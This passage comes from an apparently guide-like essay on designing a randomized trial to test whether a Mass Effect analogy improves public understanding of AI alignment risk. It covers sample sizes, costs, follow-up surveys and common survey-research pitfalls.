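Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw four at a time and chose the most and least compelling. The messages about extinction did worst, and those about jobs and children did best. One message told a story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It did so badly that it pulled down the average for the mental health theme. But one sentence is too short for readers to become absorbed, so this isn't much evidence against stories. The method also measures which messages people prefer, not what they learn from them.

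A true story did better than warnings from AI leaders in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about a message. In July 2026, focus groups heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about AI. Conservatives in particular found this unconvincing. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says that catastrophic risks no longer struck people as implausible.

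The firm changed other parts of the script too and had no control group, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the attack. The groups also supported the policies Engagious tested whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, which is another reason not to treat support for a policy as evidence that people understand the risk behind it.

None of these tests shows whether people could explain how the harm would happen. A communicator will need to run a new test to find out whether *Mass Effect* helps people do this.

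### A trial with three groups

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a good model in *The As-If Machine*, although they studied science funding and attacks on satellites rather than AI risk. They randomly assigned 1,007 people in one experiment and 894 in another to three groups. One group worked with an AI system to write a story about how the problem would affect their own lives. Another read a story by an expert, and the third used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

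Compared with the expert's story, the personal one made the problem feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. It raised support for the related policies by 0.16 standard deviations in the first but 0.54 in the second. If the researchers had measured only how close the problem felt, the two experiments would have looked about equally successful.

A trial of the *Mass Effect* explanation could work as follows:

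1. Recruit members of the public and ask which games they have played, with *Mass Effect* as one title in a long list.
2. Randomly assign each person to one of three texts of equal length.
3. Have them read the text and answer the questions, starting with the open ones.
4. Ask them again four weeks later, with a new situation in place of the potholes.

The first text is the sample explanation from the section on *Mass Effect*. The second is a plain version that makes the same claim and describes the same attack on Hugging Face, but uses the call center instead of the Leviathans. If only one of them mentioned the attack, that might explain any difference in results. The third text is about something unrelated, such as how bees find flowers. Comparing the second text with the third shows whether the explanation works at all, and comparing the first with the second shows what the game adds.

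Reading anything about AI might also affect people's answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* controls for this by using as its baseline a *Wired* article about AI that doesn't mention existential risk. A trial with enough money could add a fourth group that reads a similar text.

### How many people the trial needs

The formula for comparing the averages of two groups is:

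n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold in a two-sided test. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning a four in five chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. The top of the formula comes to about 15.7, so a difference of 0.2 requires 15.7 ÷ 0.04, or about 392 people per group. A similar formula for percentages gives the last row of this table:

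| Difference to detect | People per group | To recruit per group if 20% drop out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 392 | 490 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 1,960 |
| A misconception falls from 50% to 40% | 390 | 490 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. Adding the game to a good explanation will probably improve understanding less than giving people that explanation instead of a text about bees. In experiments on other subjects, stories had no clear advantage over non-narrative messages in changing beliefs. A trial with 490 people per group could probably show that the explanations work without showing whether *Mass Effect* adds anything.

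These illustrative figures assume random assignment of individuals and only one comparison. Comparing three groups in pairs on six outcomes gives 18 comparisons, which makes at least one false positive likely. The simplest remedy is to choose one main outcome and one main comparison before starting, and treat everything else as exploratory. If all three comparisons on the main outcome matter equally, the researchers can divide the 5% threshold by three. They would then need about 524 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2, and would have to recruit about 655 per group.

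The cost depends mostly on how long the survey takes. Wilson recruited 80 people online for about $126, or $1.57 each, for a three-minute text and two questions. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 per person for a session that took 38 minutes on average. Recruiting 1,470 people for the three groups would cost about $2,300 at Wilson's rate and $24,000 at Hou's, excluding payment for the follow-up. A teacher who can't afford either can still ask 20 students the question about potholes, which may reveal a sentence that everyone misunderstands but won't measure an effect.

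### Common errors

Fans of the game already know who the Reapers are, so they may understand a summary that confuses everyone else. They may also have firm opinions about the ending. The trial should also include people who have never played, and the researchers can assign texts separately within each group so that fans don't end up mostly with one text.

Researchers should test people again later, not only right after the story. People may remember a text for five minutes without having learned much from it, and stories can have delayed effects, so the first result may be too high or too low. At the follow-up, researchers should check whether more people dropped out of one group than another. If those who found *Mass Effect* silly didn't come back, the remaining results will make the game look more effective than it was.

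A later test also needs the control group, because opinions can change for reasons unrelated to the story. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share of Americans who mentioned AI among the three most likely causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. A charity that surveyed its audience twice during 2026 could easily have mistaken the effect of the news for the effect of its own work.

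Researchers can cue the answers they want. Engagious heard participants mention *The Terminator* and *2001* after its script had included the words "science fiction" and "Hollywood", and it acknowledges that this may have prompted them. Wilson asked people directly how his text had changed their concern, which invites them to report a change. Asking how concerned they are and comparing the groups is better. The answer format matters too. People in AI Impacts' poll gave lower estimates when they chose from ranges, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Every group should therefore get the same format.

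If a text has no overall effect, researchers may still find a subgroup it seemed to work on, such as women under 30 or people with a degree, and report only that result. They should write down which subgroups they will examine before the study and report the results for all of them. Ashkinaze and colleagues preregistered their prediction that people who knew less about the subject would respond more. That makes their result more credible than one found by searching afterwards, although the support for it was weaker in the second experiment.

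### What to do with the results

Suppose half of the people who read about bees think that a dangerous AI would have to be conscious or hate humans. The share is 40% among people who read the plain explanation and 39% among those who read the *Mass Effect* one. Comprehension is equally good in both groups. The explanation works, but the game hasn't clearly added anything. With about 390 people per group, the margin of error on the one-point difference is about seven points either way, so *Mass Effect* could still have a modest advantage. The communicator can use *Mass Effect* with people who enjoy it and the call center with everyone else. Better teaching wouldn't be a good reason for a charity to pay for an expensive film about the Reapers, but a much larger audience might be.

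A worse result would be that the *Mass Effect* version raises concern more than the plain text does, but 55% of its readers hold the misconception and few can explain what went wrong with the potholes. The communicator should then stop using that version, even if audiences love it. The open answers may show where it fails. If people write that the AI "turned against its creators", for example, the communicator needs to make it clearer that the Intelligence was still trying to preserve life. The revised version should be tested on new people, because the first group has already seen the questions.

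Another possible result is that *Mass Effect* improves comprehension and corrects the misconception without changing people's estimates of the risk, their support for regulation or their behavior. If the aim was to explain alignment, the story has succeeded, and making it more frightening could undo what people have learned. Arguments about how likely the risk is and calls to action can come separately. If the gain in comprehension has disappeared four weeks later, the easiest thing to try next is a short reminder with a new example.
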